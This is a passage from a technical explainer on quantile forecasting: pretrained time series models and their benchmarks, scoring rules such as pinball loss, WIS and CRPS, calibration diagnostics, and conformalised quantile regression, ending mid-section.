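### Pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model, or time series foundation model, trains once on a very large collection of series and can then forecast series outside that collection. The user supplies the history and any covariates, and the model returns quantiles without further fitting, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

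The t0 models, from a start-up named The Forecasting Company, are a typical example:

1. The model subtracts a running mean from each series and divides by a running standard deviation, so that a café and a supermarket look alike. It then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that is nearly linear around zero and compresses large values like a logarithm.
2. It cuts the series into patches of 32 time steps and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
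3. Some of its layers pass information along the time axis, and others pass it between the series and its covariates.
4. A quantile head outputs quantiles for each future step, and the model reverses the scaling.

Step 4 is valid because quantiles are equivariant under increasing transformations. Training on scaled values is also valid because it amounts to using a generalised piecewise linear score.

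t0-alpha, the smaller of the two t0 models, outputs levels 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and its loss weights them 0.175, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.175. Each weight is the width of the band of levels nearest to that quantile, so the weighted sum approximates an average over all levels. The head uses positive increments, so the quantiles cannot cross.

Most recent models learn to forecast many steps at once by training on series with random runs of patches blanked out. The model has to fill in these gaps or continue past them. To forecast, it treats the future as another gap and fills it in a single pass, up to 1,024 steps for t0-alpha.

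To forecast over longer horizons, a model must use its own earlier forecasts as input. Feeding back only the median is simplest but discards the uncertainty. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moirai 2.0, a model from Salesforce, instead makes a new forecast from every quantile of the previous step, then reduces the enlarged set of values to the original quantile levels. t0-alpha does the same with blocks of 1,024 steps and five paths, one per level. This is still an approximation, because a series has far less than a one-in-ten chance of staying at its 0.9-quantile for 1,024 steps in a row.

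Meyer and colleagues tested these options on 138 series with a horizon of 3,072 steps. Carrying all five quantiles was 4.8% more accurate on average than carrying the median. But it took 14 times as long as forecasting the whole horizon in one pass, which was about as accurate overall. Updating the history with real observations every 32 steps helped far more, cutting the error by more than half, but this is possible only if the forecaster can wait to issue the later forecasts.

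### Toto 2.0 and the three-valued gradient

Toto is a family of pretrained models from Datadog, a computer-monitoring company. For each future step, its first version output the parameters of a mixture of Student-t distributions, which are bell-shaped like the normal but have heavier tails, instead of quantiles. Training maximised the probability of the observed values. According to *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026), the team abandoned this approach because, as the models grew, the mixture became numerically unstable when values inside the network were large and diverged when predictions approached zero.

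The loss of a bell-shaped distribution with centre m and scale s contains the logarithm of s and the ratio (y − m)/s, where y is the observed value. If a series barely moves, as when a server reports zero errors for hours, the best-fitting scale shrinks towards zero. The logarithm then falls without limit, and the ratio becomes very large at the first unexpected value. The pinball loss avoids both problems because it does not divide by a scale and cannot fall below zero.

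Toto 2.0, released in June 2026, has a quantile head with nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Its training loss is the average of the nine pinball losses, and it sorts the predicted quantiles when it forecasts.

The new loss created a problem that boosting users would recognise. Neural networks learn by following the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each output. For a forecast q at level τ, the pinball gradient is

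- −τ if the outcome is above q,
- 0 if it equals q,
- 1 − τ if it is below q.

At τ = 0.9, the pinball loss has a gradient of −0.9 whether the outcome is one unit above the forecast or 1,000 units above it. Under squared error, the gradients would be −2 and −2,000. The average pinball gradient, F(q) − τ, shrinks as the forecast q approaches the right quantile, but it measures the error in probability rather than in the outcome's units. A 0.9-quantile forecast above every outcome has an average gradient of 0.1 whether it is 10 units too high or 10,000.

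In boosting, resetting the leaves determined the size of each adjustment. In a network, the optimiser does this when it converts gradients into weight changes. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the direction of each change mainly from the gradient's sign and its size from how much the gradient varies between training steps. Khwaja and colleagues argue that this can work over a narrower range when gradients take only three values. A newer optimiser, Muon, updates a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the strength of the update in different directions. It drops AdamW's estimate of variation, a drawback that the team thought outweighed Muon's benefits for the pinball loss. They chose NorMuon, which restores the estimate for each neuron instead of each weight, and kept AdamW for the input and output layers.

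Khwaja and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for AdamW's weakness, and it is plausible. The gradient of the pinball loss makes the choice of optimiser matter more, but good models can still be trained on this loss, as Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 were.

Toto 2.0 comes in five sizes, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, all with the same recipe. Its training data are 42.5% Datadog's internal measurements and 57.5% synthetic series. A search over possible mixtures had removed all public data, so the models were not trained on any of the public series that researchers use to compare forecasters. In June they nevertheless ranked first on GIFT-Eval and TIME. Larger versions were generally better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 313 million to 2.5 billion parameters lowered the error on GIFT-Eval by only about 1%.

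### Where the models stand

Most comparisons use three public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from 23 data sets, fev-bench has 100 tasks, 42 of them with covariates, and TIME has 98 tasks from 50 new data sets (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026). All three score models against the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. On GIFT-Eval and TIME, the score is the model's CRPS divided by the naive forecast's, so lower is better. On fev-bench, it is the percentage by which the model reduces the pinball loss, so higher is better.

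The table shows the results that Meyer and colleagues compiled in September 2026 for models used without any retraining.

| Model (maker) | Parameters | Quantile levels | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM-3 (Google) | 331 million | nine, 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.456 | 0.536 | 48.7% |
| t0-beta (The Forecasting Company) | 256 million | 21, 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.474 | 0.555 | 46.7% |
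| Toto 2.0, largest (Datadog) | 2.45 billion | nine, 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.476 | 0.539 | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 (NXAI) | 82.5 million | evenly spaced | 0.478 | – | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 119 million | 21, including 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.485 | 0.556 | 47.3% |

All five models output quantiles directly. *Cadence*, a 2026 paper on compressing demand data, gives the quantile levels for TimesFM-3, and *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) describes its model's evenly spaced levels and pinball loss. Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, and it led all three benchmarks in September. Its weights are free to download from Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* page under a non-commercial licence.

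Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (15 October 2026) ranks the 209-million-parameter Timestral first among pretrained models on all three benchmarks, ahead of Chronos-2. Like Chronos-2, Timestral outputs a set of quantiles. It also comes in versions with 5, 28 and 123 million parameters. The 28-million version beats Chronos-2, which is about four times its size, on GIFT-Eval and TIME, and the 123-million version comes within 0.2% of the largest model's score.

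Pretrained models also beat older methods trained separately for each task. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on fev-bench. For quantile forecasts, Chronos-2's skill score was 15.1 percentage points above that of the best task-specific model, the Temporal Fusion Transformer. For point forecasts, its score was 11.8 points above CatBoost's, a boosted-tree library. Chronos-2 was also about 1,000 times faster than the best task-specific probabilistic method, including that method's training time.

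These rankings are less informative than they look, partly because the leading models are close together. t0-beta leads the largest Toto model on GIFT-Eval by 0.45%. The best model on average is also often not the best on a given task. According to The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), t0-beta beat Chronos-2 on 43 of the 100 fev-bench tasks and TimesFM-3 on 25, although both have higher average scores. A shop with a few months of its own records can test several of these models on them in an afternoon and learn more than it could from the leaderboard.

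The test data may also have been in the training data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a count of 401 data sets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 pretrained models, of which only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training collection. For example, a popular software guide compares models on electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria in late 2014, and a common training collection contains that data twice. When Meyer and colleagues repeated the test on late 2024, every model's error was 2 to 2.6 times as large. Leakage doesn't explain all of the increase, because the error of the seasonal naive forecast, which has no training data, was also 1.9 times as large. But the ranking changed as well, with the small version of Chronos-2 behind t0-alpha on the 2014 data and ahead of it on the 2024 data.

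The benchmarks have different defences. On fev-bench, if a model's makers declare that they trained on a data set, the model gets the score of an older model for that task. Podest and colleagues trained a separate version of TiRex-2 for each of the two benchmarks, leaving out the overlapping data. Qiao and colleagues used recent data sets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never included. (Two of them work at Datadog, whose models did well on TIME.)

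A lower pinball loss does not guarantee better decisions. Macrocosm, a company that models the US power grid, tested several pretrained models on hourly electricity prices in Texas from January 2024 to May 2026. Chronos-2 had an average error of 13.90 dollars per megawatt-hour, against 23.57 for repeating the latest complete day's prices. Yet trading on the repeated prices gave a slightly better ratio of profit to risk than trading on Chronos-2's forecasts, 1.27 against 1.25. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error and the best ratio, 1.47. Macrocosm picked the best trading rule for each model in hindsight, which inflates all the ratios, but they show that a large gain in accuracy can bring little benefit to a particular user.

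### What covariates add

The accuracy of conditional quantiles depends on the information used to estimate them, and pretrained models vary in how well they use covariates. Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha with and without covariates on each of the 30 fev-bench tasks that have covariates known in advance. Including the covariates raised the skill score from 36.7% to 43.0%. For German electricity prices, supplying the grid operator's forecasts of load, wind and solar power cut the pinball loss by 51%. For a chain of drugstores, supplying promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43%.

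However, 11 of the 30 tasks got worse, one of them by 15%. A model fitted to the shop's own data can learn that a covariate is useless and give it a weight near zero. A pretrained model has to infer this from the history it receives, and t0-alpha sometimes does so incorrectly. One way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which briefly continues its training on the user's own series. Laglil and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently improved accuracy across a range of data sets.

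### Levels beyond 0.9

Shops that want to keep stockouts rare, and banks that have to survive bad days, need quantiles at levels such as 0.95 or 0.99. Toto 2.0, TimesFM-3 and t0-alpha do not output these levels. When a user asks t0-alpha's software for the 0.99-quantile, it returns the 0.9-quantile, so about 11% of outcomes exceed the answer instead of 1%. The output heads of Chronos-2 and t0-beta include levels from 0.01 to 0.99.

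GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench give little reason to forecast extreme quantiles. All three benchmarks average the pinball loss over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so a model's forecast at 0.99 doesn't affect its score.

If the model stops at 0.9, the forecaster can extrapolate by assuming a shape for the tail. An exponential tail, in which each further step up in demand cuts the remaining probability by the same factor, is easy to fit through the top two quantiles. For τ above 0.9,

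τ-quantile = q₀.₉ + s × ln(0.1/(1 − τ)), with s = (q₀.₉ − q₀.₇₅)/ln(2.5).

Suppose the 0.75-quantile of demand is 60 units and the 0.9-quantile is 80. An exponential tail through these two points has a scale s of about 21.8, which puts the 0.99-quantile at about 130. Meyer and colleagues applied tails of this kind to t0-alpha without further training, and the pinball loss at 0.99 fell from 0.164 to 0.088. The exponential shape is an assumption, and it will overestimate high quantiles when a shop's size limits demand and underestimate them for quantities with heavier tails, such as power prices.

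### No joint paths

A quantile head describes each future day separately. It can give the 0.9-quantile for Monday and for Tuesday, but not the probability that both days are busy or the 0.9-quantile of their total. As in the earlier example of a weekly order, the daily 0.9-quantiles add up to more than the 0.9-quantile of the total.

Models that simulate whole paths, such as Toto 1.0 and the original Chronos, do not have this problem, but they take more computing time. Toto 1.0 needed about two hours to draw 256 samples per forecast on a set of 12 tasks. A quantile model can still forecast a weekly total directly, but only if that total is chosen in advance. A battery operator who decides hour by hour when to charge needs paths, because the decisions depend on the whole sequence of prices.

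### Failures on simple patterns

High average scores can hide failures on series that a person would find easy. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, built a test suite named SimpleTimeBench from 28 artificial processes, including straight lines, sine waves, exponential growth and random noise. In October 2026 they reported results for Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto. (Their Toto is the first version, and they did not test TimesFM-3, t0 or Timestral.)

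All three models biased their forecasts of trends and cycles towards the historical average, and the forecasts moved only about half as much as the real series. The models did badly on exponential growth, where the right answer is obvious from the curve.

The most striking failures involved covariates. In one test, the covariate was a copy of the target, shifted to reveal its future values, so copying the covariate would have given a nearly perfect forecast. But on a random walk, the ratio of Chronos-2's error to that of repeating the last value fell only from 1.02 without the covariate to 0.98 with it.

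Ghoroghchian and colleagues also tested the models on real data from two gauges about 100 miles apart on the Delaware River, where changes at the upper gauge reach the lower one roughly 14 hours later. They compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that trains in minutes. Access to the upstream gauge reduced DLinear's error by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69, and Chronos-2's by 6%, from 7.16 to 6.74. The two models ended up nearly equal because Chronos-2 was much better without the upstream gauge. An average score would therefore not reveal how little Chronos-2 used the upstream data.

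Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series improved several measures on them by more than 50%, and fine-tuning it on leading covariates cut its errors by 17% to 24%. But fine-tuning it on the whole suite brought only marginal gains. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture cannot hold all these skills at once, although they accept that longer training might help. The failure also doesn't occur with all covariates. In the German electricity example, t0-alpha's loss roughly doubled when Meyer and colleagues shifted the covariates by 16 hours, so the model was clearly using their timing. The covariates in that example extended over the forecast period, while most of SimpleTimeBench's had to be matched to the target with a delay.

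Newer and larger models have not entirely closed the gap with classical methods. Khwaja and colleagues had Toto 2.0 forecast a sum of three regular cycles for 8,192 steps, twice the length of its training windows. The two largest versions kept the pattern much better than Chronos-2 did, but even the largest lost some of it. A properly fitted seasonal model would have continued the pattern cleanly. Khwaja and colleagues also say that classical methods are still better at widening prediction intervals appropriately as the horizon grows.

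## How are quantile forecasts scored and compared?

Coverage is easy to check, but a useless forecast can have perfect coverage. If a forecaster predicts a million units on nine days out of ten and zero on the tenth, demand will be at or below the forecast on 90% of days, just as a 0.9-quantile requires. More realistically, in the larger shop with quiet and busy days, a forecast of 242 units every day has 90% coverage overall, but almost 100% on quiet days and 80% on busy ones.

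The average pinball loss is higher for these forecasts than for better ones. When a forecast equals the true 0.9-quantile of a normal distribution, its expected loss is about 0.18 times the standard deviation, so the loss falls as good covariates narrow the distribution. The expected loss is higher when the forecast differs from the true quantile.

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, separate these effects by writing the average loss as

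miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast. The other two terms depend on a corrected forecast, which replaces each forecast value with the actual τ-quantile of demand on the days that had that value. Miscalibration is how much this correction lowers the loss, and discrimination is how much lower the corrected forecast's loss is than that of the best constant forecast.

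| Forecast of the 0.9-quantile | Coverage | Average loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 242 every day | 90% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 | 7.00 |
| 213 on quiet days, 264 on busy days | 90% | 5.27 | 0 | 1.73 | 7.00 |
| 223 on quiet days, 274 on busy days | 96% | 5.63 | 0.36 | 1.73 | 7.00 |

The last forecast is 10 units too high every day, but it has a lower loss than the perfectly calibrated constant. Its error is also easier to fix, because subtracting 10 units calibrates it, while no adjustment to the constant would help the shop identify busy days.

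### Scoring an interval

Many forecasters publish central prediction intervals instead of separate quantiles. Let l and u be the ends of an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. The interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval),

where the distance is zero if the outcome is inside. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. The width is 20 and the penalty is 4 × 10, so the score is 60. For a 95% interval, each unit outside would cost 40 instead of 4.

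The interval score is a rescaled sum of two pinball losses. The ends of the interval, l and u, are the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. If the outcome y is inside the interval, their pinball losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which sum to (α/2)(u − l). If y is below l, the losses are (1 − α/2)(l − y) and (α/2)(u − y), which sum to (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y). The case where y is above u is symmetrical. Multiplying these sums by 2/α gives the interval score.

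Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, combine a median m and K central intervals into the weighted interval score, or WIS:

WIS = (½|y − m| + sum of (αₖ/2) × interval score k) / (K + ½).

The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ, so each interval contributes the sum of its two pinball losses. The term ½|y − m| is the pinball loss of the median. The WIS is therefore twice the average pinball loss over all 2K + 1 quantiles. If the median in the example is 50, the three pinball losses are 7.5, 10 and 7.5, and the WIS is 16.7.

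The interval form is useful because it splits the score into the width of the intervals and the penalties for forecasting too high or too low. Bracher and colleagues compared two models' one-week-ahead forecasts of the 2016–17 US flu season. The models were about equally sharp, but one had larger penalties, which gave it a worse WIS (0.35 percentage points, against 0.25). Coverage alone would have made that model look better, because its 80% intervals contained 88% of the observations, which is closer to 80% than the other model's 100%.

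### From a few quantiles to the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, measures how far a forecast distribution F is from the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number it equals the absolute error.

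The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels. To see why, think of the pinball loss as a charge for each small step along the number line between the forecast and the outcome. The charge per unit is τ if the forecast is the lower of the two and 1 − τ if it is the higher. Now fix a point x and add up the charges at that point over all levels:

- If x is below the outcome, the levels that incur a charge are those whose quantile is at or below x, which are the levels up to F(x). The integral of τ from 0 to F(x) is F(x)²/2.
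- If x is above the outcome, the levels that incur a charge are those from F(x) to 1. The integral of 1 − τ over them is (1 − F(x))²/2.

Both are half the integrand of the CRPS at x, so integrating over x gives half the CRPS.

With evenly spread levels, twice the average pinball loss approximates the CRPS. *CRPS Learning* (2021) uses this to combine forecasts level by level, and *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses a similar sum to score weather forecasts. The result depends on which levels are used. For a correct normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1, the expected CRPS is 0.564. The nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 give 0.617 because they leave out the extreme levels, where pinball losses are small. A grid of 23 levels with extra ones near 0 and 1 gives 0.503. Models can therefore be compared fairly on any one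 grid, but scores from different grids are not comparable. Across 26 flu models, Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the CRPS and the WIS with 23 levels.

*TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for tabular data, avoids part of the approximation by joining neighbouring quantiles with straight lines and integrating exactly.

The main alternative for whole distributions is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A handful of quantiles does not determine that probability, especially in the tails. The logarithmic score and the WIS can also disagree. Bracher and colleagues consider a day on which 190 patients need hospital beds. One forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The logarithmic score is better for the first forecast,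 because its wider spread makes 190 slightly more probable. The WIS is better for the second, whose quantiles are closer to 190. The second forecast's WIS is 88.9, against 105.3 for the first, according to *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which replaced slightly wrong figures. A hospital that planned for the 0.95-quantile would have had 128 beds with the second forecast and 118 with the first, so distance from the outcome seems the more relevant criterion here. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be more suitable where a single misguided forecast has severe consequences.

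### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A large public test of these scores came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams submitted 23 quantiles for each target, which gave a median and 11 central intervals. The quantile levels were 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99.

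Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared the models in pairs because not every team forecast every state and week, and a team that skipped the hard weeks would have had a misleadingly good average. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for disease forecasting with wastewater data, describes the calculation, which takes the ratio of average scores for each pair of models and then gives each model the geometric mean of its ratios. The Hub rescaled the results so that a simple baseline, which used the latest week's deaths as its median, had a relative WIS of 1.

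| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative WIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 |
| Hub baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 46% | 87% | 3.17 |

The Hub's ensemble, which for most of the period took the median of all the models' forecasts at each quantile level, had the lowest relative WIS. It was rarely the best model for a particular state and week, but it was the only model in the top half more than 75% of the time. Nine models did no better than the baseline.

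Users need to see both coverage and the WIS, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Coverage counts the outcomes outside an interval without measuring how far outside they are, so a model can have nearly the baseline's coverage and three times its error, as the last row of the table shows. A model can also have a good WIS but poor coverage. In the second row, USC-SI_kJalpha beat the baseline's WIS by 25%, yet its 95% intervals missed the outcome almost half the time, and a hospital that had relied on them as a worst case would have been badly prepared.

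The averages also hide how models performed in the weeks that mattered most. Models generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, and in some waves the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring models only on such turning points can favour those that regularly predict extreme changes, because the selected weeks leave out their false alarms. In *When are predictions useful?*, Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024) propose a different change to the WIS, a threshold that depends on what the forecast is for.

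### Comparing series of different sizes

Pinball loss, WIS and CRPS are all in the units of the outcome, so series with large values dominate an average. Bracher and colleagues defend this for deaths, since forecasting 200 when 400 people die is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 die. Even so, the Hub left the national total out of its averages because its scores would have dominated those of the states.

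Losses in different units, such as megawatts and dollars, need rescaling before they can be averaged. The weighted quantile loss divides the summed pinball loss by the sum of the absolute outcomes. The M5 sales competition divided each product's loss by the average absolute day-to-day change in its past sales. A skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's loss to a baseline's, so the ensemble's relative WIS of 0.61 corresponds to a skill of 39%.

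Averaging loss ratios in the ordinary way can make either of two models look worse, depending on which one is the baseline. Suppose a model has half the baseline's loss on one series and twice its loss on another. The ratios average 1.25, which makes the model look worse than the baseline. If the two models swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

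A good average ratio also doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Qiao and colleagues show a forecast by TimesFM 2.5, an earlier version of Google's pretrained model, that has a scaled error of only 0.66 but misses the spikes that are the series' most distinctive feature.

Dividing each error by its own outcome, as percentage errors do, is more dangerous because it changes which forecast is best. In Gneiting's simulation, a forecaster who always said 0.05 narrowly beat one who knew the true conditional mean on absolute error. The gaps were far larger on mean absolute percentage error, which, as a ratio, was 258,000 for the forecaster who knew the mean, 14,000 for the one who always said 0.05, and 1.00 for one who always said 0.0000000001. When Gneiting divided the error by the forecast instead of the outcome, a forecaster who always said 5 beat the one who knew the mean, 0.87 against 0.97. Percentage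 errors are still common in business. About 45% of respondents used them in two surveys that Gneiting cites, from 2006 and 2007.

### Reliability diagrams

A quantile reliability diagram is the graphical counterpart of the split into miscalibration and discrimination. It plots the forecast value on the horizontal axis and the actual τ-quantile of the outcomes that followed forecasts of that value on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and points above it mean the forecasts were too low.

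Suppose the larger shop's forecaster issues a 0.9-quantile of 230 on quiet days and 242 on busy ones. Average coverage is 90%, so checking that alone would not reveal a problem. On the diagram, the forecast of 230 is at a height of 213 and the forecast of 242 is at 264, which shows that the quiet-day forecast is too high and the busy-day forecast too low. The constant forecast of 242 is a single point on the diagonal, and only its discrimination of zero shows that it ignores the type of day.

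Real forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so the diagram has to group similar ones. Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression, which sorts the days by forecast and merges neighbouring groups until the estimated quantiles no longer fall as the forecast rises. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to choose the groups, and the estimates of miscalibration and discrimination can't be negative. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) adds up the terms over all quantile levels to split the CRPS in the same way.

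### Murphy diagrams

Two consistent scores can rank the same pair of forecasts differently, as the pinball loss and its logarithmic version did for the small shop's forecasts of 40 and 85 at τ = 0.75. Ehm and colleagues give a way to check whether the choice of score matters.

For any threshold θ, the elementary score is the loss from a wrong bet on whether the outcome will exceed θ. The loss is τ if the outcome is above θ but the forecast is not, 1 − τ if the forecast is above θ but the outcome is not, and zero otherwise. A Murphy diagram plots a forecast's average elementary score against θ. If one forecast's curve is never above another's, that forecast is at least as good under every consistent score, because each consistent score is a weighted sum of elementary scores with no negative weights. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which consistent score is used.

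| Threshold θ | Forecast of 40 | Forecast of 50 | Forecast of 85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 to 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 to 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 to 50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50 to 85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 85 to 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

These are totals for the five days. The curves for 40 and 85 cross, and the curve for 50 is never above either. Multiplying each total by the width of its band and adding the results gives pinball losses of 60, 52.5 and 61.25. A table like this is enough for any data set, because the curves change only at the forecasts and outcomes.

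With real data, a small gap between two curves may be due to chance, so Ehm and colleagues add 95% confidence bands to the difference. Confidence bands and significance tests are harder to construct for many related series. According to Bracher and colleagues, the Diebold-Mariano test, the usual test for a difference between two forecasters, has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for many locations whose errors are related.

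### Are pretrained models calibrated?

The public benchmarks rank pretrained models by CRPS or pinball loss, which mix calibration with sharpness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration separately, by averaging the absolute difference between level and coverage over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. They tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong on six data sets, alongside ARIMA, a classical statistical model, and N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained on each data set.

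The pretrained models' calibration errors were mostly around 0.05 or less, and generally lower than those of ARIMA and N-BEATS, whose intervals were too wide. On monthly patent counts, however, every model was badly calibrated and overconfident. An error of 0.05 is good but not negligible. If 15% of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile and 85% fall below the 0.9 quantile, the 80% interval between them contains only 70% of outcomes.

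Adler and colleagues also replaced the models' final layers. Quantile heads were about as well calibrated as Student-t distributions and mixtures of distributions, while normal distributions gave intervals that were too wide. On long horizons, models that fed their own forecasts back in became overconfident, especially when they forecast only a few steps at a time.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be perfectly calibrated by this measure even if it ignored its inputs and always predicted the overall distribution. Any measure of average coverage has this weakness. Their main measure also stops at the 0.9 level, so it provides no evidence about the 0.99-quantile.

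Results from live testing are less settled. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores models on forecasts made before the outcomes exist, which rules out leakage. The table gives some of the average ranks among 12 models on ten data sets in June 2026. The squared-error column uses the root mean squared error, which depends only on the models' mean forecasts.

| Model | Average rank by squared error | Average rank by CRPS |
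| --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Toto 1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

TimesFM-2.5 ranked first by squared error but ninth by CRPS, behind ARIMA. Moirai 2.0 ranked first by CRPS, and Toto 1.0 ranked second by CRPS but last by squared error. Some disagreement between the two scores is normal, because a model can forecast the mean well and the spread badly. Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal to poor calibration and changing data. They conclude that older benchmarks, on which Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 had the best CRPS of the models they compare, are a poor guide to live use.

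One month of data cannot support so strong a conclusion. In weekly CRPS rankings for weeks 27 to 30 of the year, the lead passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, three of which had done badly in June. The software may also have affected the results. LiveHouse-TS scores a model that supplies only a single number as though it had put all its probability on that number. If the software failed to read some models' quantiles, their CRPS would therefore rise while their squared error stayed the same, which is the pattern in the table. This is only a conjecture, but comparing each model's coverage with its CRPS would test it quickly.

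## Can the stated coverage of a quantile forecast be guaranteed?

On new data, a fitted high quantile tends to have too few outcomes below it, even if the linear specification is correct. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated the shortfall. With d covariates and n observations, the coverage of a fitted quantile above the median is approximately

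τ − (τ − ½) × d/n.

The formula assumes normally distributed covariates, noise that does not depend on them, and many more observations than covariates. The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters. A shop that stocks to a 0.9-quantile fitted on 200 days of sales with 20 covariates gets coverage of about 86%, so it runs short on about 14% of days instead of 10%. At the 0.95 level it would run short on about 9.5% of days instead of 5%. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) reports a harder simulated case with 300 observations and 90 covariates, in which more than 20% of new outcomes exceeded the fitted 0.9-quantile.

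Most of the shortfall comes from errors in the coefficients, which make the forecast too high on some days and too low on others. Suppose demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10, and the forecast of the 0.9-quantile is 5 units too high on half the days and 5 units too low on the rest. Coverage is 96% on the days when the forecast is too high and 78% on the others, an average of 87%. The errors do not cancel because demand is less likely to fall just above a high quantile than just below it.

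Flexible models can do much worse. Bai and colleagues fitted the 0.9-quantile on six public data sets. Linear models covered between 88.6% and 90.1% of new outcomes, a small neural network between 76% and 89%, and a larger network between 63% and 88%. Quantile forests, however, often cover too much, and the pretrained models that Adler and colleagues tested were mostly well calibrated.

### Correcting an interval with held-out cases

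Conformal prediction corrects an interval by measuring errors on cases that the model has not seen. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed it from the late 1990s. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the forecaster fits a point forecast to part of the data, collects its absolute errors on the rest, and sets the interval to each new forecast plus or minus a high quantile of those errors. The interval has the same width every day, so it works badly for the shop with quiet and busy days.

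Conformalised quantile regression, or CQR, starts from quantile forecasts instead, so the width can vary. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, introduced it. For an 80% interval, the steps are:

1. Split the past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles on the training set, using any method.
3. Give each calibration case a score, which is the larger of (lower forecast − outcome) and (outcome − upper forecast).
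4. With m calibration cases, sort the scores and take the one at rank 0.8 × (m + 1), rounded up.
5. For each new case, subtract this score from the lower forecast and add it to the upper one.

If the forecast interval is 30 to 60 units and demand is 65, the score is 5 because demand is 5 units above the interval. If demand is 57, the score is −3 because demand is 3 units inside the nearer end.

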